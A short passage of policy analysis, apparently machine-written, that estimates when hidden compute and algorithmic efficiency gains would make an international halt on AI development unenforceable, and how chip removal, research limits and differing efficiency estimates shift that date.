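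Two signals look good for a halt and two look bad. The effects of the two bad ones multiply, so the shortfall shrinks by a factor of six each year, from 100 to about 17 after one year and about three after two, and disappears in summer 2029. The larger share of chips at known sites does not change this, because the number of hidden chips still doubled. Greater public concern does not change the date either, but it makes governments more likely to act before then. If they need two years to organize a halt, they have to begin by summer 2027.

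By the same calculation, finding and removing half the hidden chips at the start would delay the date by less than five months. Research restrictions that cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold would delay it by about 19 months.

The answer also depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency gains is right. At MIRI's 60-fold rate, the shortfall would disappear by the end of 2027, before a two-year effort could succeed. At Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate, it would last until about the end of 2030. A government in this position would learn more from a better estimate of efficiency gains than from another poll or a more exact count of data centers.
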